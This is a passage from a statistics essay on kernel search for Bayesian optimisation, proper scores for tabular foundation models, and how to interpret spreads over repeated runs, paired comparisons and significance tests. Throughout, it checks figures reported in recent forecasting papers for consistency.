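The sum or product of two kernels is also a kernel, so a program can build new ones and the analyst need not choose from a short list. For example, multiplying a periodic kernel by a squared exponential gives a kernel for patterns that repeat but gradually change shape.

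Suwandi, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Kernel Design for Bayesian Optimization Is a Piece of CAKE*, used a language model to propose combinations of kernels for Bayesian optimisation, a way to find the best input to a function that takes substantial resources to evaluate. The program fits a Gaussian process to the evaluations so far and uses its predictions to choose the next input.

A method called CAKE starts with six basic kernels. In each round, it gives OpenAI's GPT-4o mini language model the data and pairs of existing kernels with their scores, and asks for a better combination. It does this five times per round, and 70% of the time it also asks the model to replace one part of the best kernel. The ten best kernels go on to the next round.

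The search scores kernels by the Bayesian information criterion (also called the Schwarz criterion), a penalised NLML computed on the evaluations so far. It does not use point error on held-out data.

Suwandi and colleagues found that some kernels with good scores suggested disappointing inputs to try next. They therefore choose the kernel with the highest value of

$$\frac{e^{-\text{BIC}_k}}{\sum_{k'} e^{-\text{BIC}_{k'}}} \times \text{EI}_k$$

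where $\text{EI}_k$ is the expected improvement, the average amount by which the input that kernel $k$ suggests should beat the best result so far. On its usual scale, the criterion is twice the penalised NLML, so this formula squares the approximate Bayes factor. A lead of 3 nats would give a weight ratio of about 400, where the usual approximation to posterior odds gives 20.

The main results measure how well the optimisation went. For 60 tasks that involved tuning machine learning models, Suwandi and colleagues report the accuracy of the tuned models, averaged over 20 random seeds. CAKE had the highest average accuracy for all five types of model. They also compared the full method with versions that used only one part of it to choose kernels. On a summary score where lower is better, the full method scored 1.04, expected improvement alone scored 2.40, and the information criterion alone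 scored 3.02. So the most probable kernel was not the most useful for this purpose, although the criterion helped when combined with expected improvement.

The paper reports regret on a set of mathematical test functions, with a standard error in parentheses. Regret is the gap between the best value the search found and the true optimum, so it is never negative. Some of the standard errors cannot be right, because the standard error of non-negative numbers cannot be larger than their average. On one function, CAKE has an average regret of 0.0001 and a standard error of 0.0529. The figures in parentheses must be either mistakes or some other quantity.

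### Forecasters without kernels

The same question arises for models without a kernel or marginal likelihood, such as tabular foundation models. These are neural networks trained in advance to work with new tables of data. They predict the missing outcomes in a table from the rows with known outcomes, without further training. Many of them produce full predictive distributions, but the standard benchmarks for them score regression mostly by RMSE and similar measures of point predictions.

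Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *ScoringBench*, built a benchmark that computes MAE and RMSE alongside the CRPS, interval scores and many other proper scores. It has 101 regression datasets, each with at most 2,400 training rows and 600 test rows per fold in five-fold cross-validation. Landsgesell and colleagues ranked 51 models on each dataset and averaged the ranks. Some of the CRPS results from September 2026 were:

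| Model | Average CRPS rank | Median CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EXAONE Tabular | 8.72 | 0.378 |
| TabPFN v3 | 8.73 | 0.373 |
| TabICLv2 | 14.12 | 0.392 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 18.21 | 0.378 |
| TabICLv2 with recalibrated distributions | 31.96 | 0.408 |
| CatBoost, predicting quantiles | 36.59 | 0.482 |
| XGBoost, adapted to predict distributions | 39.03 | 0.475 |

The first four are tabular foundation models. CatBoost and XGBoost are older methods that combine many decision trees, and they are well behind.

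The models are in a different order in the two columns, although both use the CRPS. TabPFN v3 has a slightly lower median than EXAONE Tabular but is just behind it on average rank. TabPFN v2.5 has the same median as EXAONE Tabular, but its average rank is more than nine places worse. Average ranks exaggerate small differences here because about twenty of the 51 models are fine-tuned versions of TabPFN v2.5 with very similar scores, so a small change in CRPS can move a model past many of them.

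The fifth row shows the effect of changing the predictive distribution. Landsgesell and colleagues used a standard recalibration method to build new distributions around TabICLv2's predictions. This raised the median CRPS by 4% and worsened the average rank by almost 18 places. They explain that TabICLv2 already learns its distributions by approximately minimising the CRPS, so recalibration disturbed what the model did well.

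Landsgesell and colleagues conclude that the ranking of models depends on the score. Their example is TabPFN v2.6, which has an average CRPS rank of 22.9 and changes position from one leaderboard to another. On their measure of effect size, the differences in CRPS between the leading models are negligible, so another score can easily reorder them. The gap between the foundation models and the tree-based methods is much larger, and it would take a very different score to reverse it.

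Rankings can change more in other settings. Landsgesell and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Merkle and Steyvers ranked forecasters by two proper scores, the log score and the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.15, whereas identical rankings would have a correlation of 1.

Landsgesell and colleagues acknowledge that the cap on training rows may favor the foundation models in the ranking, because methods such as XGBoost benefit more from large datasets.

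### Training on one score and testing on another

A related set of experiments asks whether a model does best on the score it was trained for. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, fine-tuned TabPFN v2.5 on various scores and tested every version on all of them. Many of the scores came from one family, the energy scores:

$$\mathbb{E}|X-y|^\beta - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}|X-X'|^\beta$$

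Here $\beta$ is between 0 and 2, $X$ and $X'$ are defined as before, and $\beta = 1$ gives the CRPS. At $\beta = 2$, for a forecast with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the first term is $(\mu-y)^2 + \sigma^2$ and the second is $\sigma^2$, so only the squared error of the mean is left. Unlike the CRPS, which depends on the whole distribution, this score ignores the error bars.

Versions trained with a given $\beta$ were often not the best when tested with that $\beta$. The version trained with $\beta = 0.5$ was among the best at every value, including those close to squared error. On the ScoringBench leaderboard for the CRPS, the best version of TabPFN v2.5 was trained on a different score, which applies a logarithmic penalty to the cumulative probabilities. That version's average rank was 11.1.

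Training on squared error lowered RMSE by only about 1% on average. It also improved the average CRPS rank from 18.2 to 14.8, although squared error does not depend on the error bars. The effect of this training on scores that depend on the predictive density was smaller and sometimes negative.

Landsgesell and colleagues suggest that the training score may interact with training length, model capacity and other settings, but their experiments do not separate these causes. They recommend tuning the training score like any other setting. This is consistent with Petit and colleagues' finding that fitting Gaussian processes by NLML gave a lower test squared error than fitting them by squared error itself.

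## How to read standard deviations over repeated runs

Many of the gaps in these comparisons are small enough that rerunning the experiment could change them. In the opening table, kernel A's MAE is 0.09 °C lower than kernel B's, and the standard deviations over repeated runs are 0.08 and 0.09 °C. Kernel B's NLML is 7.7 nats lower, with standard deviations of about 4. Whether either gap is convincing depends on what the analyst changed between runs, the number of runs, and whether both kernels used the same data in each run.

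### What a run changes

| What the analyst changes | What the spread reflects | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random seed, with the data fixed | Luck in training, such as a network's starting weights | Luck in which data the analyst had |
| Train–test split of one dataset | Which points the model learns from and which it has to predict | How another dataset of the same kind would have turned out |
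| The whole dataset, as in a simulation | Luck in the data as well as in training | Whether other kinds of problem would give the same result |

Suppose an analyst trains a network with ten seeds and tests each version on the same 30 days. If those days include an unusual cold spell, it affects all ten MAEs, and their standard deviation does not measure how much the MAE would change on a different set of days.

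This missing part can be large. For Gaussian errors centred on zero, the standard deviation of a single absolute error is about 0.76 times its mean, so an MAE over 30 independent test days has a standard deviation of about 14% of its mean, or 0.20 °C for kernel A. Reducing that to 0.08 °C would take about 180 days. If the opening table's ±0.08 comes from fresh test days in each run, each run must have had about that many. If the runs had fewer, they probably shared most of their test days.

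New datasets give the most informative spread, but they are usually available only in simulations, such as Griffiths's 1,000 artificial light curves. Someone with one real temperature record has to use splits of that record instead.

### Seeds and exact Gaussian processes

The NLML of an exact Gaussian process depends only on the training data and the hyperparameters, so if the data are fixed, a random seed can change it only by changing where the optimiser starts.

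scikit-learn's *Gaussian Processes*, the user guide to a popular Python library, explains that the first search always starts from the hyperparameters the user supplied and that any further searches start from random ones. With no further searches, every seed gives the same NLML and the standard deviation is exactly zero.

In the guide's example, one local optimum treats all the variation as noise, and another, with a higher likelihood, fits most of the variation. An optimiser that starts in the wrong place can still converge to the noise-only optimum.

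Suppose seven of ten seeds reach an NLML of 243.0 and the other three stop at 251.0. The summary is 245.4 ± 3.9, which looks like ordinary random variation, although no run scored near 245. The relevant figure is 243.0, because the lowest NLML a kernel can reach on a dataset is fixed and the other three runs did not reach it. A second kernel that scored 244.5 on every seed would be worse, even though its average would be better.

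The analyst should take the MAE from the run with the lowest NLML. Choosing the seed with the lowest test MAE would be a mistake because it uses the test data to pick the model.

The number of random starts needed depends on how easy the better optimum is to find. If each start has a 70% chance of finding it, three starts all miss it 2.7% of the time. If the chance is only 20%, it takes 14 starts to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

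Seeds have a different effect when the software uses a random approximation of the kernel. *How Good are Low-Rank Approximations in Gaussian Process Regression?* (Daskalakis, Dellaportas and Panos, 2022) studies random Fourier features, which replace the covariance matrix with one built from $r$ randomly chosen cosine functions. For $N$ observations, this cuts the computation from about $N^3$ steps to about $r^3 + r^2N$, but two seeds give different NLMLs at identical hyperparameters. The lowest value is not the one to report here, because it may come from a draw that happened to suit the data.

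They prove that, for the squared exponential kernel, enough features keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the approximate and exact distributions of the data below $\varepsilon N$ with high probability. With 120 observations and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 1.2 nats. The number of features in their guarantee grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about four times as many. Their alternative keeps the largest terms of a series expansion of the kernel, involves no random draws, and did better in their experiments.

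### Standard deviation and standard error

The standard deviation measures how much the runs differ from one another, and the standard error measures the uncertainty in their average. For $n$ independent runs, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$. Adding runs shrinks the standard error but not the standard deviation. Papers print either one after the ± sign, so readers need to check which one a paper reports.

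With few runs, even the standard deviation is a rough estimate. If the results are Gaussian, $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, where $s$ is the estimate and $\sigma$ the true value. This gives the following 95% intervals:

| Runs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Half-width of the interval for the mean, in estimated standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
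| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.72 |
| 25 | 0.78 to 1.4 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.2 | 0.20 |

If the 0.08 for kernel A comes from five runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.23. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$ by default, which lowers the estimate by 11% for five runs and 18% for three.

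Overlap between two ± ranges, which readers often check, doesn't account for the number of runs. The MAE ranges in the opening table would overlap just as much with five independent runs per kernel as with 100, but the gap of 0.09 °C would be 1.7 standard errors with five runs and 7.5 with 100.

### Comparing models on the same splits

Overlapping ranges are even less informative when both models face the same splits. Suppose two models, A and B (unrelated to the two kernels), have these MAEs on five splits:

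| | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 | Split 4 | Split 5 | Mean ± standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.20 ± 0.32 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 1.33 | 0.76 | 1.13 | 1.53 | 1.14 ± 0.30 |
| A minus B | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 ± 0.014 |

Model B does better on every split, even though the summaries overlap almost completely. Nearly all of the spread comes from differences between the splits, since the fifth is twice as hard as the third for both models. The gap between the models is about 0.06, which is 9.5 times the standard error of the paired differences (0.006). Treating the two rows as unrelated samples gives a standard error of 0.20, which makes the gap look negligible.

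In general, the variance of the difference is

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across runs. It is above 0.999 in this example. For the MAEs in the opening table, the standard deviation of the difference would be 0.12 °C if $\rho = 0$ and 0.04 °C if $\rho = 0.9$. With five runs, kernel A's lead would be 1.7 standard errors in the first case and 5.1 in the second. The table doesn't contain $\rho$, so a reader cannot choose between them. The analyst could settle the matter by printing the mean and standard deviation of the differences.

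Pairing helps only if the paired runs have something in common. When the data are fixed and only the seed changes, the third run of one network is unrelated to the third run of another, so $\rho$ is close to zero and the unpaired calculation is about right.

### Splits that share training data

The figure of 9.5 standard errors is too high because the five differences are not independent. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three-quarters of their points. An odd cluster of readings that happens to favor model B will be in most of the training sets, so it will favor B in most of the splits.

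Suppose every pair of differences has correlation $c$ and true variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of their mean over $k$ splits is $\sigma^2[c + (1-c)/k]$. The sample variance $s^2$ has an expected value of only $\sigma^2(1-c)$, because a shift common to all the splits does not appear as spread. Putting the two together, the variance of the mean is about

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

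The usual t-test leaves out the second term. Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio's corrected resampled t-test sets $c$ to the fraction of the data in the test set, so $c/(1-c)$ is the number of test points divided by the number of training points, or 0.25 for five folds. This correction raises the standard error in the example from 0.0063 to 0.0095 and lowers the ratio from 9.5 to 6.3. With four degrees of freedom, the p-value rises from 0.0007 to 0.003, so model B's advantage is still statistically significant.

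The correction matters much more with many splits. Mohammed and Cawley used 100 random splits with about a tenth of the data held back. With this design, the uncorrected factor is 0.01 and the corrected one is 0.12, so the corrected standard error is about 3.5 times the usual one. Drawing more splits can make the uncorrected standard error as small as desired, but the corrected one never falls below $s\sqrt{1/9}$, because the dataset has not grown.

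The test still assumes that the differences are roughly Gaussian, and its value for $c$ is a convenient guess that we cannot check from the data. Nadeau and Bengio designed the test for random splits, so applying it to cross-validation folds is an approximation.

### Rank tests over datasets

Rank tests do not need the differences to be Gaussian. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares two models by ranking the differences by absolute size and summing the ranks that favor each model. It assumes that the differences are independent and symmetric about their center. With only five differences, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so the test cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold even if one model wins all five comparisons.

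For more than two models, the Friedman test ranks them on each dataset and asks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance. If they do, the usual follow-up treats two of $m$ models as different when their average ranks over $N$ datasets are further apart than the critical difference

$$q\sqrt{\frac{m(m+1)}{6N}}$$

where $q$ depends on $m$ and the significance level. This is the test that Mohammed and Cawley used on their seven kernels. It assumes that the $N$ sets of ranks are independent, which is reasonable for unrelated datasets and not for splits of the same one.

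*Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (Ober and Rasmussen, 2019) compared ten ways of training a network on nine datasets and applied the test to ranks over all the splits. By held-out log score, the best method had an average rank of 3.29, the third best 4.55 and the worst 8.28. If each dataset counts once, the critical difference for ten methods is 4.5, and only the worst method is distinguishable from the best. If each dataset had 20 splits and every split counted, the critical difference would be 1.0, and the third method would also be significantly worse than the best. The second calculation applies only to these nine datasets, not to datasets in general, and even for these nine it treats overlapping splits as independent.

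Ranks also ignore how much the methods differ. A method that is 1% better on eight datasets and three times worse on the ninth will have an excellent average rank.

### The Diebold–Mariano test for forecasts

A temperature forecaster usually has one long test period instead of many splits. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano's test, from 1995, uses each day of that period as an observation. Let $d_t$ be the first model's loss on day $t$ minus the second's, where the loss can be the absolute error, the log score or the CRPS. With $T$ days and forecasts made $h$ days ahead, the statistic is

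$$\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\gamma_j\right)/T}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of the $d_t$, $\gamma_0$ is their variance and $\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differences $j$ days apart. If the two models are equally good, the statistic is approximately a standard Gaussian when $T$ is large.

The covariances are needed because one unexpected event can affect several forecasts made days ahead. A warm front that arrives unexpectedly on Tuesday spoils both the Tuesday and the Wednesday forecasts made two days ahead. Suppose the average difference over 100 days is 0.05 °C with a standard deviation of 0.25 °C. Ignoring the covariances, the ratio of the average difference to its standard error is 2.0, which is just significant. If differences on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.4, the variance of the average is 1.8 times as large and the ratio falls to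 1.5.

The test assumes that the average, variance and covariances of $d_t$ stay the same throughout the period. This assumption would fail if one model were better in winter and the other in summer. The test also compares only the two given series of forecasts, so it does not show what would happen if the analyst retrained the models on other data.

### Why NLMLs vary so much between splits

Most of the variation behind the standard deviations of about 4 nats in the opening table is probably common to both kernels, because an unusually changeable season raises the NLML of every kernel. Comparing these standard deviations directly with the gap of 7.7 nats therefore probably overstates the uncertainty in the gap. Under the true model with fixed hyperparameters, the quadratic form in the NLML follows a chi-squared distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom, so the NLML's standard deviation between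 datasets is $\sqrt{n/2}$, or 7.7 nats for 120 days. Fitting the overall scale moves this variation into the log-determinant but doesn't remove it.

The difference in NLML between two models scored on the same data varies much less than either NLML. Suppose the data are 120 independent readings with a standard deviation of 1. One model uses the correct standard deviation and the other uses 1.1. Their NLMLs have standard deviations of 7.7 and 6.4 nats. The difference averages 1.0 nat in favor of the correct model. Its standard deviation is 1.3 nats, because both scores increase with the same sum of squares.

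Splits of a single dataset vary less than new datasets do, since they share most of their points. If each run trained on a random 120 out of 150 independent readings, the standard deviation of the NLML would be about 3.5 nats, close to the figures in the opening table. Training sets of different sizes add further common variation, because the NLML is a sum over observations, and so does standardising the outputs separately in each run.

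With five runs, kernel B's lead would be 3.1 standard errors if the correlation were zero and 13 if it were 0.95, before any correction for shared training data.

### When one bad run decides the average

MAEs from different splits are usually of similar size, but log scores need not be, since one overconfident miss can cost thousands of nats. Ober and Rasmussen also tested their networks on splits that leave gaps in the training inputs, so that a network does well only if its error bars widen inside the gaps. These are some of the results for a dataset called naval, with signs reversed so that a lower log score is better:

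| Network | RMSE | Log score ± standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two hidden layers, trained on a penalised marginal likelihood | 0.01 | 12,294.53 ± 7,478.34 |
| One hidden layer, trained the same way | 0.01 | 716.29 ± 516.48 |
| Two hidden layers, ordinary penalised training | 0.03 | 61.22 ± 28.17 |
| One hidden layer, with uncertainty about the noise level built in | 0.01 | 1.17 ± 0.80 |

The first network's point forecasts are among the best. If its predictions were Gaussian, a score of 12,294 would mean that its errors were typically more than 150 times the standard deviation it predicted. On ordinary random splits of the same dataset, it scored −8.58 ± 0.03, almost the best of the ten methods.

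The standard error can help estimate how many splits went wrong. If one split out of $k$ has a huge score $X$ and the others are near zero, the mean and the standard error are both about $X/k$. With two or three equally bad splits, the standard error is roughly 60 to 70% of the mean. The first network's standard error is 61% of its mean, so two or three very bad splits probably account for nearly the whole average.

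An ordinary t-test is badly misleading here. The gap between 12,294 and 1.17 is only 1.6 standard errors, which would not count as significant, because the splits that raise the average so much also inflate its standard error. A median or an average rank would be less affected by those splits, but it could hide the failures, and anyone relying on the error bars needs to know that they sometimes fail completely. The simplest solution is to look at every split. Ober and Rasmussen did this for the networks with uncertain noise levels and found no catastrophic failure behind their poor averages on naval and one other dataset.

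### Three tables from 2026

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Multi-Scale Time-Series Modeling with a Single Operator*, introduce SIGMA, a network that smooths a time series by learned amounts before forecasting it. They repeated each experiment three times and printed standard deviations for SIGMA and one rival, AMD. Some of the mean squared errors, averaged over four forecast horizons, were:

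| Dataset | SIGMA | AMD | Gap in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | 0.458 ± 0.001 | 0.546 ± 0.000 | over 100 |
| ETTm1 | 0.383 ± 0.003 | 0.395 ± 0.003 | 4.9 |
| ETTh1 | 0.443 ± 0.004 | 0.447 ± 0.004 | 1.2 |
| ETTm2 | 0.276 ± 0.001 | 0.285 ± 0.043 | 0.4 |
| ETTh2 | 0.376 ± 0.003 | 0.376 ± 0.022 | 0 |

The SIGMA paper concludes that SIGMA's gains are "stable across runs and not attributable to random fluctuations". This is true for Traffic, where the gap is too large to be plausibly explained by lucky seeds, but not for ETTm2, a set of electricity transformer readings taken every 15 minutes.

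If AMD's mean of 0.285 and standard deviation of 0.043 on ETTm2 come from the same three runs, at least one of those runs must have scored 0.261 or lower, which beats every run of SIGMA. Two runs at 0.260 and one at 0.335 would produce AMD's figures, and so would two at 0.310 and one at 0.235. SIGMA would lose two of the three runs in the first case and win two in the second, so the figures don't settle which model wins more often. They do support the conclusion that SIGMA is much more consistent from seed to seed, which is useful to someone who can train a model only once.

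A network called WPMixer came closer to SIGMA than AMD did on this dataset, scoring 0.279, only 0.003 behind, but the comparison gives no standard deviation for it. On the Weather dataset, AMD's error is 0.263 in the main results but 0.283 ± 0.001 in the table of standard deviations, a difference of 20 times the stated standard deviation.

The standard deviation over seeds also doesn't show how much the results would vary across test periods, because Lee and colleagues split each dataset only once, in time order. The ETTm2 test set has 11,521 forecast windows, but each starts 15 minutes after the last, so together they cover about 120 days. The longest forecasts run for seven and a half days, so only about 16 fit into that period without overlapping. A Diebold–Mariano test on these forecasts would have to allow for correlations between windows up to 719 steps apart.

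Patil, Fenn and Xu (2026), in *Hyperbolic Time Series Forecasting with Learnable Decomposition and Manifold Dynamics*, trained their network, HyperForecast, with five seeds on seven datasets to confirm that its gains were not seed noise. The standard deviations are mostly small, but the headline mean squared error is lower than the five-seed average in 25 of the 28 combinations of dataset and horizon, equal in two and higher in one. If the headline runs were typical, about half would have errors above the average.

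Averaging over the four horizons gives the following comparison with TimeBase, the closest rival from another group on all seven datasets:

| Dataset | HyperForecast, headline | HyperForecast, five-seed average | TimeBase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather | 0.218 | 0.222 | 0.219 |
| AQShunyi | 0.657 | 0.663 | 0.674 |
| AQWan | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.779 |
| ZafNoo | 0.485 | 0.491 | 0.495 |
| PM2.5 | 0.410 | 0.424 | 0.428 |
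| Temp | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.187 |
| Wind | 0.930 | 0.934 | 0.940 |

HyperForecast's first place on Weather disappears, and its lead on PM2.5 shrinks from 0.018 to 0.004. The standard deviations at single horizons on PM2.5 run from 0.010 to 0.027. Its large lead on Temp is unaffected. The pattern may arise because Patil and colleagues chose the settings for each horizon by validation error, which tends to favor lucky runs as well as good settings. TimeBase's figures may be equally lucky, but it has no repeated runs to check.

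Paired reporting avoids some of these problems. Nasr, Elham and Sheikh (2026), in *MAST*, compared Gaussian process methods that combine a few results from an accurate simulation with many from one that needs less computation. They repeated each experiment with 25 seeds, drawing new training points each time and keeping the test points fixed. For each seed, they divided each method's RMSE by that of a plain Gaussian process trained only on accurate results, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the 25 ratios. In the five-split example above, dividing model B's MAE by model A's on each split gives 0.950 ± 0.005, which removes the overlap.

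Averaging ratios gives increases in error more weight than equivalent decreases. A method that doubles the error on one seed and halves it on another has an average ratio of 1.25, although the two changes cancel out. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios would fix this. The ratios also pair each method only with the plain Gaussian process. On the Borehole test function, MAST's average ratio is 0.88 and a Bayesian neural network's is 0.98, but judging that gap properly would require the 25 differences between those two methods.
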